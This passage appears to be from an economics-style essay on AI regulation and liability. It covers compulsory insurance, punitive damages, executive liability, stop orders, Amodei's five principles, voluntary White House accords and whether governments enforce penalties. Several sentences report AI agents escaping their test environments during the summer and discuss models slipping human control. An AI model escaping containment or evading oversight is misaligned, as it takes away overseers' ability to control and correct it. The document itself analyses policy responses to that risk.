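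The result depends on whether the insurer can check the precaution. If it can't, it charges the same premium whether or not the developer takes the precaution, so the developer has no reason to pay for safety. The developer may even become less careful, because the insurer now covers the $2 billion that the developer would otherwise have lost. Compulsory insurance would still do some good, because a developer that has to pay $100 million for insurance won't release a model worth only $60 million to it.

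American nuclear plants already work under such a system. Each site must carry about $500 million of insurance, and the owners of all the reactors share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. But the law caps liability at that total, and the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion.

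AI insurers also lack data, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas car insurers can study millions of crashes. Major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Supporters of compulsory insurance can reply that insurers don't need to know the exact risk to demand tests and charge more to companies that fail them. The announcement of a talk by Weil at Harvard College (2026) describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so small developers would not need cover for a pandemic.

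If no insurer will sell the required policy, the requirement becomes a ban. That may be the right result for a very dangerous model, but insurers could also refuse because they don't understand the technology. A legislature that makes insurance compulsory in effect gives private insurers the power to approve models, and it should decide whether it wants them to have that power.

### Large damages after a small accident

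For harms too large for any insurance to cover, Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. A dangerous model may cause a smaller accident first, or cause only the smaller accident. If that accident shows that the developer was running a much larger risk, a court could add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss and are meant to punish or deter. The court would set them to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

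Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. That is an expected $100 million, which nobody could collect afterwards. The same weakness has a 2 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident. To make the developer take the larger risk into account, the court would set the punitive damages at

$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{0.02} = \$5\text{ billion}$$

A developer worth $20 billion could pay this. It would then expect to lose $100 million through punitive damages alone, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

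Current American law would not allow such an award. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards can be ten or more times the ordinary damages, which would limit this one to less than $500 million. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main defects in existing law. A statute that set out the formula in advance would at least give developers fair warning, but the Supreme Court might still strike it down.

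Juries would also struggle to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If one jury put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the first would award $50 billion and the second $500 million for the same accident. Legislatures could reduce this variation by leaving the calculation to judges or a panel of experts, though experts disagree about these risks too. Weil's supporters can fairly say that even a poor estimate is better than the present estimate of zero.

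A more troubling objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a company could stop an AI agent from causing minor, visible damage without making it any less likely to escape human control. Weil would therefore award higher damages when preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the catastrophe. A court would need to understand the model well to apply that test.

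Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the proposal fails entirely for a catastrophe that gives no warning. He also notes that liability can't easily make a company pay for the harm caused by a race it starts. If one developer advances the frontier and its rivals cut corners to keep up, a court will not hold the first developer responsible for what the others do.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem of frontier AI. His case is strong for dangers that first cause accidents a company can pay for. When the first accident could be the catastrophe itself, a government has to act before it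 happens.

### Making executives pay

Making executives personally liable for damages gives the people who make the decisions more to lose, even though they own less than the company and couldn't pay for the harm either. Without that liability, an executive may lose shares and a job if a risky decision turns out badly, but keep a fortune in other assets. Personal liability puts that fortune at risk too, and prison can deter someone who has no money left.

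Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found evidence that this changes behavior by studying banks in nineteenth-century New England in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). New laws on married women's property shielded part of a household's wealth from the husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Bankers who married after the change ran their banks with more debt and broke lending rules more often, and their banks lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. These bankers may have differed in other ways, but the effect was strongest where the wife had brought the most property to the marriage.

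British regulators have required senior bankers to accept specific responsibilities since 2016. In a 2020 review, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the system had improved behavior. This is weaker evidence, because firms had a reason to praise the system to the regulator that enforces it.

In workplace safety, the best-known American case followed a 2010 explosion that killed 29 people at a coal mine in West Virginia. Six years later, Don Blankenship, who had run the company that owned the mine, went to prison for a year for conspiring to violate safety standards. The case shows that a court can convict a chief executive on evidence of how he ran the company, though a single conviction can't show how other mine owners responded.

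On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law and the law of public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and released it carelessly, contributing to suicides, mass shootings and addiction among children. It also alleges that Altman chose which features went into production, and it seeks to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The state has yet to prove any of this at trial.

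Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September. Attorney General James Uthmeier had also expanded an earlier investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

OpenAI could pay for the harms Florida describes, since the company is worth more than $850 billion according to the complaint. The claim against Altman matters because he would owe a personal judgment himself, whereas all the shareholders bear the cost of a company fine. But companies often promise to cover their executives' legal bills and buy insurance to do so. Unless the law forbids this, the shareholders may still end up paying.

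Personal liability can also make executives too cautious, because they would bear much of the loss from a bad release and only a small part of the benefit from a good one. Some would respond by documenting every decision or by delegating the dangerous ones to a subordinate. Rules that name the responsible executive in advance, as the British ones do, make it harder to shift responsibility by delegating. Personal liability does not deter an executive who sincerely believes that the model is safe, and it cannot be enforced after a disaster that leaves no prosecutors.

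### A price or a prohibition?

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay for conduct that the law permits, from sanctions, which punish conduct that it forbids. A company that pays a pollution tax has done nothing wrong, whereas paying a speeding fine doesn't give a driver permission to speed.

Suppose a developer loses $20 million for each month it spends testing. If the government charges it $19 million for each of the three recommended months it skips, the developer will skip all three. A charge of $21 million would lead it to complete all three, so a small mistake in setting the charge can reverse the result.

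Now suppose the law requires three months of testing and punishes any developer that does less. The testing costs $60 million, so an expected penalty of $70 million is enough to make the developer comply, and so is one of $700 million. Lawmakers don't have to set the penalty precisely, as long as the expected penalty exceeds the cost of testing. But they do have to choose the right testing period, because the developer will test for exactly as long as the law requires.

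Cooter concluded that a price is better when officials can measure the harm but don't know which precautions are best, and that a prohibition is better when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm from falling short of it. With frontier models, officials don't know the harm or the best precautions very well, but it seems easier to list the required tests than to put a price on an engineered pandemic.

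A company that couldn't pay all the damages it would owe can treat some prohibitions as prices. Bankruptcy limits what the developer worth $2 billion can lose to that amount, so it can treat a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster as a $20 million expense. To prevent that, the law has to block the release itself.

### Stopping the release

A stop order works on a company of any size because it doesn't depend on what the company could pay. It can also cost a company far more than a fine. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing estimated the following January that the grounding would cost it nearly $19 billion, while the criminal fine in its 2021 settlement was $244 million.

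In September, Florida asked a court for something similar, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The restriction on new models would apply before a model exists, so the judge would have to decide how dangerous it might become without being able to examine it.

Governments can decide whether a model is deployed at several points. Under a stop order, the company may go ahead until officials find a reason to intervene, so a slow or understaffed agency lets dangerous models through. If the company needs approval before release, it has to wait until officials are satisfied, and such an agency also delays safe models. A license covers the whole company, so the threat of losing it puts all the company's products at stake. Withdrawal from the market comes last and does the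 least good when the danger is irreversible, as with a model that people have already downloaded.

Each of these orders still needs a penalty large enough to make defiance unprofitable. Defiance is much easier to notice when a company sells a product to the public than when it secretly trains or uses a model inside its own data center. A government can also order cloud providers and app stores to stop carrying a public product.

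### Why optimistic developers need more than a bill for damages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles give a reason to require approval even from companies with unlimited money, which is that excessive optimism about risk weakens deterrence. Suppose a regulator thinks a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, while the developer sincerely believes the chance is 0.2 percent. A developer that would have to pay for all the harm expects to pay $20 million, the same amount the $2 billion company expected to lose, so it too refuses the $50 million precaution.

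The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how much the system harms people outside the transaction. In the second period, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. Without regulation, developers release too much because they ignore most of the harm to outsiders and underestimate it.

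Guerreiro and colleagues consider two taxes. The first charges developers for the harm that actually occurs. It works perfectly if developers and the regulator hold the same beliefs, but fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator, for the reason in the example.

The second tax charges developers in advance for the harm the regulator expects. This corrects much of the problem but doesn't produce the right amount of testing. A developer that expects good results thinks a profitable release will probably follow a test, so it values the test more and tests on too many people. In one version of the model, a developer that considers a test twice as valuable relative to its cost would include four times as many users.

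The regulator could correct this by adjusting the tax to each developer's beliefs, but it can't observe those beliefs. If it asked, developers would overstate their pessimism to pay less.

In the model, the solution is for the regulator to control how many people can use a system. The regulator allows full release when uncertainty is low, but when it is high, the regulator limits the first release to a set number of users, studies the results, and then either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works when developers can't pay for all the harm, whereas a tax on actual harm fails in that case even if everyone agrees about the risk.

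Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company choosing such a test voluntarily. They say liability would work better if developers know much more about the risk than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce damages.

The conclusion follows partly from the model's use of the regulator's beliefs to measure welfare in every outcome. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. A regulator that overestimates the danger would block useful systems, and the model would count this as a success.

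It also assumes that outside harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small test fairly safe. That is reasonable for a chatbot that spreads false information, but much less so for an AI model that could help a single terrorist or break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July before any release. For such dangers, the first stage has to be a secure test without public users. In the theoretical model, the best policy for a release that can't be undone is simpler: permit it only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

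### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes five principles for American legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. All frontier companies would have to give embedded evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic had already promised.

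The government could block a model's commercial release, or its internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Blocking internal training or use covers harm that approval before release would miss, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

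Amodei's most unusual proposal is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

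Such a wait doesn't have to delay sales, because it restricts how the company uses the model in its own research. It does slow progress on the next model. Parekh reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. If all of them have to wait, their ranking may hardly change.

The law would have to say what counts as "significantly" more capable, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. It would also need a way to tell which model wrote a piece of research code. Embedded evaluators could check this, so they are essential to the speed limit. Amodei's fifth principle, to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, is even vaguer. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew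 what pacing meant in practice, and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version unless someone worked out the enforcement first.

David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, arguing that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports his first point. A $50 million testing program would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10 percent for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

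A rule can strengthen large companies without being designed to. A study that tracked websites after Europe's GDPR took effect found that they were more likely to drop their smaller vendors, and that concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

According to Parekh's summary, Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That exemption answers much of the complaint about small custom models, but it doesn't help a new company that wants to reach the frontier. It also has a drawback, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their guardrails. Legislators could ease the burden on newcomers by funding the tests with a levy on revenue. Anthropic would then pay far more than a start-up for the same test, which would make it easier to see whether Anthropic wanted safety or protection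 from competition.

### Mistakes before release and mistakes after it

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches on four grounds. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about risks and precautions, and it costs little to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both problems apply to catastrophic AI risk, which favors regulation. But developers know more than officials about their own models, so regulators will often make mistakes when deciding which models to approve.

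Suppose one model in a hundred would cause $10 billion of harm, and a three-month review costs society $60 million per model in lost benefits. Reviewing a hundred models costs $6 billion, so it is worthwhile if it has a better than 60 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. If the harm were only $1 billion, even a perfect review would cost more than it saved, and the government should let companies release their models and pay damages. If the harm were $1 trillion, a review that caught just 1 percent of dangerous models would be worthwhile.

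Officials can reduce the burden of review by reviewing only models with new and dangerous capabilities. They may be reluctant to do so because an agency that approves a harmful product faces victims and hearings, while the people who would have benefited from a product it delayed may never know. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that far fewer new drugs reached the American market after Congress tightened the rules for approval in 1962, though critics disputed how many of the missing drugs would have been any good. Congress had acted after thalidomide injured thousands of babies abroad. An American official who doubted the evidence had kept the drug off the market at home.

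Punishing companies after the fact lets useful products reach people immediately, and a court can study what happened instead of predicting it. But the threat of punishment may fail to prevent a disaster. Nobody can undo a release that kills a million people, whereas a company can correct an unjustified delay by releasing the model later.

Approval also creates a risk if courts treat it as proof that the company was careful. A developer might then tell the regulator as little as possible and stop looking for dangers once it had permission. The regulator had certified the 737 MAX before both crashes, and Boeing employees had misled it about the plane's flight control software. Keeping companies liable after approval, as Amodei proposes, gives them a reason to keep looking for dangers that officials missed, at least up to the amount they could pay.

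## Will governments carry out their threats?

A government gains by threatening a severe penalty, because a company that believes the threat obeys the rule and the government never has to impose the penalty. But once a company has broken the rule, punishing it can't undo the violation, and the country may lose jobs, tax revenue, military technology or a lead over another country. A company that foresees this will discount the threat from the start. Economists call this a commitment problem.

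### Why a government may back down

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that announces it won't build flood defenses on a plain, hoping that nobody will live there. But people know that the government will want to protect them if enough of them build houses there, so they build anyway.

The harshest penalty can be the least credible one, because the government may lose more than it gains by imposing it. Suppose that stopping a leading AI model would cost a government $1 billion in lost taxes and in services to its own agencies. The example would deter later violations, but that deterrence is worth only $300 million to the government, so it backs down. If a fine would deter the same violations and cost the government only $100 million in lost investment, the government would impose it.

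The earlier estimate that one violation in seven leads to a fine assumed that an authority with enough staff and evidence would bring a case. If there is only an even chance that it chooses to, the probability of a fine falls to one in fourteen. The fine needed to offset a $60 million gain then doubles, from $420 million to $840 million.

Governments have backed down in this way before. In 2012 the US Justice Department let the bank HSBC pay $1.9 billion over money-laundering failures instead of prosecuting it. The next year, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had grown so large that prosecuting them might damage the economy. The commitment problem weakened the threat against HSBC but did not remove it, since the bank still paid a large penalty.

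The US government almost completely removed the threat of penalties in the case of TikTok. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner to sell it, and set penalties for app stores that kept carrying it of up to $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google evidently believed the threat, since they took the app down in January 2025. President Trump then suspended enforcement, his attorney general assured the companies that they would not have to pay, and they restored the app in February.

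In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new AI models, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). A frontier developer that hears this can reasonably conclude that Washington is less likely to punish it.

### Laws that weakened before anyone broke them

A company deciding how much to spend on compliance also has to guess whether the rule will survive. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first fine could have been as much as $100 million.

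Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has a maximum fine of $1 million and doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. But Newsom also had his own objection to SB 1047, which was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The experts he appointed after the veto recommended starting with transparency.

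The EU went further and postponed duties it had already enacted. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were due to comply by 2 August 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, taking effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

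The delay had a good reason, since the technical standards for compliance were not ready, but it still rewarded companies that had done nothing. A company that spent €10 million to be ready on time did so more than a year earlier than necessary, while a rival that bet on a postponement kept its money. Both companies will remember this when the new deadline approaches.

Frontier developers shouldn't draw the same conclusion, because the EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule. Europe's record on liability is also mixed. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI prove their claims. But Bauer notes that member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability law, which lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that it caused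 the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

In the United States, the federal government has tried to remove state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed it to win the race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it out. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered too burdensome.

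A president can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one. That is harder when Congress has passed no general AI statute. A year after the order, SB 53 is still in force, and Illinois has added a law of its own. The administration has since renewed its call for Congress to override the states, and Senator Brian Schatz and several colleagues have introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*. A company planning for 2028 still has to allow for the possibility that Congress will override state AI laws.

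### Washington's voluntary rules

Trump signed a milder version of the cancelled order in June. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models before release, PPC Land reports, but the final order cut this to 30 days after the industry and David Sacks objected. Companies can choose whether to take part. When the administration declined to publish the framework for these reviews in August, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

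On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with President Trump. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it covers independent audits and controls to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The newspaper also reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

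The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

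The companies are supposed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company writes the standards and chooses the auditor, and its own directors judge the result. Under the accord itself, a company that misses a date risks only embarrassment.

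Other laws could still give the accord some force. If a company tells customers that it meets the accord's standards when it doesn't, a state attorney general could sue it for deception. Vaguer standards would make that case harder to win.

Companies can also abandon voluntary promises when money or computing power runs short. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with 1 or 2 percent. Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory audits and binding government standards.

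The accord's defenders can reply that it took weeks to negotiate, while a statute could take years. The summer's escapes involved unreleased models, which the accord also covers. If the auditors publish useful findings, Congress will have better evidence for writing a law, but nobody has yet promised to publish them.

### Why companies pay to change the law

A company that dislikes a rule can obey it, break it, or try to get rid of it. What the rule costs the company depends on which of the first two is cheaper:

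$$\text{cost of the rule} = \min\big(k,\; p(F+L)\big)$$

Suppose a rule requires a three-month delay that costs a company $60 million per release. If the expected penalty for ignoring the rule is $10 million, the company ignores it and expects to lose $10 million. If the expected penalty rises to $100 million, the company waits and loses $60 million. Making the penalty credible therefore gives the company six times as much to gain from getting the rule abolished. Raising the penalty further adds little to that motive, because a company that obeys doesn't expect to pay it.

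A company that expects to release four models under the rule would lose $240 million by obeying it. A lobbying campaign that cuts the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points would save it $12 million on average, so a $10 million campaign is worthwhile. Lobbying is legal, so the company doesn't risk a fine. The calculation changes if the rule also holds back its rivals, which is why some developers spend money to support regulation.

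AI companies and their backers already put large sums into politics. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, though on many issues besides AI. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million that year. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. A single three-month lead might be worth $425 million to Anthropic, more than three times what Leading the Future said it had raised.

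Campaign money can deter politicians the way fines deter companies. The super PAC Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Opposing one legislator could discourage others from supporting regulation if they feared they might be next.

The elections of November 2026 made that threat less frightening. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favoring safety rules did well. It also found that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures, so a politician might conclude that supporting regulation is safe but not that it wins votes.

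Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But any law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. New rules are therefore more likely than they were in October, but companies have about as much reason as before to doubt who would enforce them before 2029.

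### Evidence that governments will act

The US government does not always protect its most valuable companies. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available, Fortune reported. Representative Lieu's office attributes the restriction to the models' advanced hacking abilities.

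However, the action was a poor example of deterrence. Anthropic had not broken a published rule, so other developers could not tell how to avoid the same treatment. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if those who comply are assured they will be left alone. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues sent a letter complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Department of War had also penalized Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models, so a company might reasonably think good relations with the administration would protect it better than good safety tests.

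A company that expects leniency from Washington also has to consider the states and Europe. The attorneys general of California, a Democrat, and Florida, a Republican, have both sued OpenAI. Governments tend to miss the same hidden violations, but their reasons for punishing a known one differ more. An official in Florida gains little from protecting California's tax revenue, and the European Commission has no stake in an American lead. If three authorities each had an independent 40 percent chance of wanting to punish a known violation, the chance that at least one would is

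$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78$$

Several proposals in Congress would reduce the number of enforcers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) describes Senate negotiations over a stronger deal, under which the federal government could stop dangerous releases but states would lose their own AI laws.

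Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, supports a single national law, arguing that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. That is a fair complaint from a company that has to file similar documents in several states. But the three leading state laws closely resemble each other, and if a single national enforcer lost interest, no one would enforce the law. Congress could standardize the rules and still let state attorneys general enforce them, as it has done with children's online privacy.

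#### Bills with daily penalties

Members of both parties have proposed fines that grow each day. The table applies three of them to a violation that lasts 90 days.

| Bill | Fine | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, 2025) | at least $1 million a day | at least $90 million |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, 2026) | at least $100,000 a day | at least $9 million |
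| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Schatz and Warner, 2026) | up to $250,000 per violation per day | up to $22.5 million for one violation |

Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems for dangerous behavior, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, and the fine would continue for as long as an unreported model stayed available. The bill from Schatz and Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

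Only Hawley's minimum of $90 million would outweigh the $60 million from early release, and only if the probability of sanction were above two-thirds. At a probability of 0.2, the expected fine would be $18 million. Anthropic would earn the Schatz–Warner daily maximum in about two minutes. A regulator that acts quickly would collect even less, since a company that withdraws its model after ten days owes only ten days of fines. In that case, though, the company may lose more from giving up its head start than from paying the fines.

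Other proposals rely less on fines. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Another bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

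Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The proposals show that penalties have support in both parties, but a developer has little reason to delay a model because of a bill that has not had a committee vote.

### Can a government tie its own hands?

Hawley's bill sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum, which would stop a court from reducing the penalty to a token amount, but the government could still ignore the violation. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act on a violation. A high minimum may even encourage officials to ignore violations, because those who think the fine is excessive can avoid it only by not bringing the case.

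Private citizens can sometimes sue to enforce a law when the government doesn't. Under the US Clean Water Act, a resident affected by pollution can give 60 days' notice and then sue the polluter, unless the authorities are already pursuing it diligently. Any civil penalty goes to the Treasury, so the resident doesn't profit from it. This works partly because factories publish their violations every month. A citizen who wanted to sue over a skipped AI test would first have to find out about it, then show a federal court a concrete injury. One House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to seek damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That would help after an accident but do little about a reckless release that happened to cause no harm.

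An agency with its own income is less vulnerable to budget cuts. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't cut its budget every year. But in 2025 the Trump administration halted much of the bureau's work, and Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw from the Fed. Independent funding protects an agency from neglect, but not from its own leaders or a new law. If fees from AI companies funded the regulator, it would also depend on the industry's success.

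A deadline for officials to review a model, such as 60 days, can help if the company has to keep waiting when they miss it. The company then has a reason to lobby for more reviewers. Something like this happened in 1992, when American drug companies, tired of slow approvals, accepted a law that charged them fees to pay for more staff at the Food and Drug Administration. But if the company may release the model once the deadline passes, a government can quietly cancel the rule by not hiring reviewers.

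Governments can also publish how they calculate penalties. The European Commission's 2006 guidelines for competition cases set a starting fine of up to 30 percent of a company's sales of the product concerned, multiplied by the number of years the violation lasted, so a company can estimate its fine before it breaks the law. The Commission can still be lenient, but EU courts expect it to justify any departure from the guidelines. A similar policy for AI could state the starting fine for releasing an untested system and how much a company would reduce it by reporting itself.

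Private lawsuits and rules that make deployment wait by default probably commit a government most firmly to its threats, because they work even when officials would prefer to do nothing. They also do the most damage if the rule is wrong, because a government that can't back down must carry out the threat even after learning that the required test is useless.

### Is restraint weakness or patience?

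Some decisions that look timid may have been sensible. Arbel argues that researchers don't yet know enough about making models safe for lawmakers to write good mandates. For example, scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may not mean a safer model. A detailed law passed now might force companies to spend months on the wrong tests. Arbel also thinks mandates have little political support in the United States.

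Arbel would start with rewards, such as tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts and a presidential medal. In Becker's framework, a reward of $s$ for waiting adds to the expected penalty, so a company waits when

$$k < p(F + L) + s$$

If an early release is worth $60 million and the expected penalty is $40 million, a reward of just over $20 million for waiting makes waiting more profitable. Rewards are also more credible than punishments, since politicians would rather give money to a national champion than take it away. The methods that rewarded companies develop could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

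The drawback of credits is that taxpayers also reward companies that would have waited anyway. Modest credits would barely affect a decision worth $425 million. Arbel concedes that safety research is hard to tell from ordinary work on better models, but expects that companies would not risk their reputations to misuse a small subsidy.

Holding off on penalties is easier to defend when a government changes a rule openly and in advance than when it excuses a company that has already broken one. The EU's postponement was an open change made in advance, but companies can't always tell whether officials are waiting for evidence or giving in to pressure. A government could make this clearer by announcing what it is waiting for, such as a finished technical standard, and by enacting penalties that take effect automatically once that condition is met.

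The argument that rules would make a country lose the AI race is different because it gives governments a reason not to regulate for as long as a rival exists. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that being ahead makes a country safer.

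Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gets only a brief advantage. Clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Dangerous abilities also spread to adversaries along with useful ones, so each country that races ahead leaves every country more exposed, including the leader.

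The point about fast imitation is strong. If a lead disappears within months, a country that pauses for three months can probably recover what it lost. But a small gap could also make politicians more anxious, since even a short delay might put the rival ahead. The evidence from environmental rules is less convincing, because few of them made a company hold back every new product while its competitors sold theirs.

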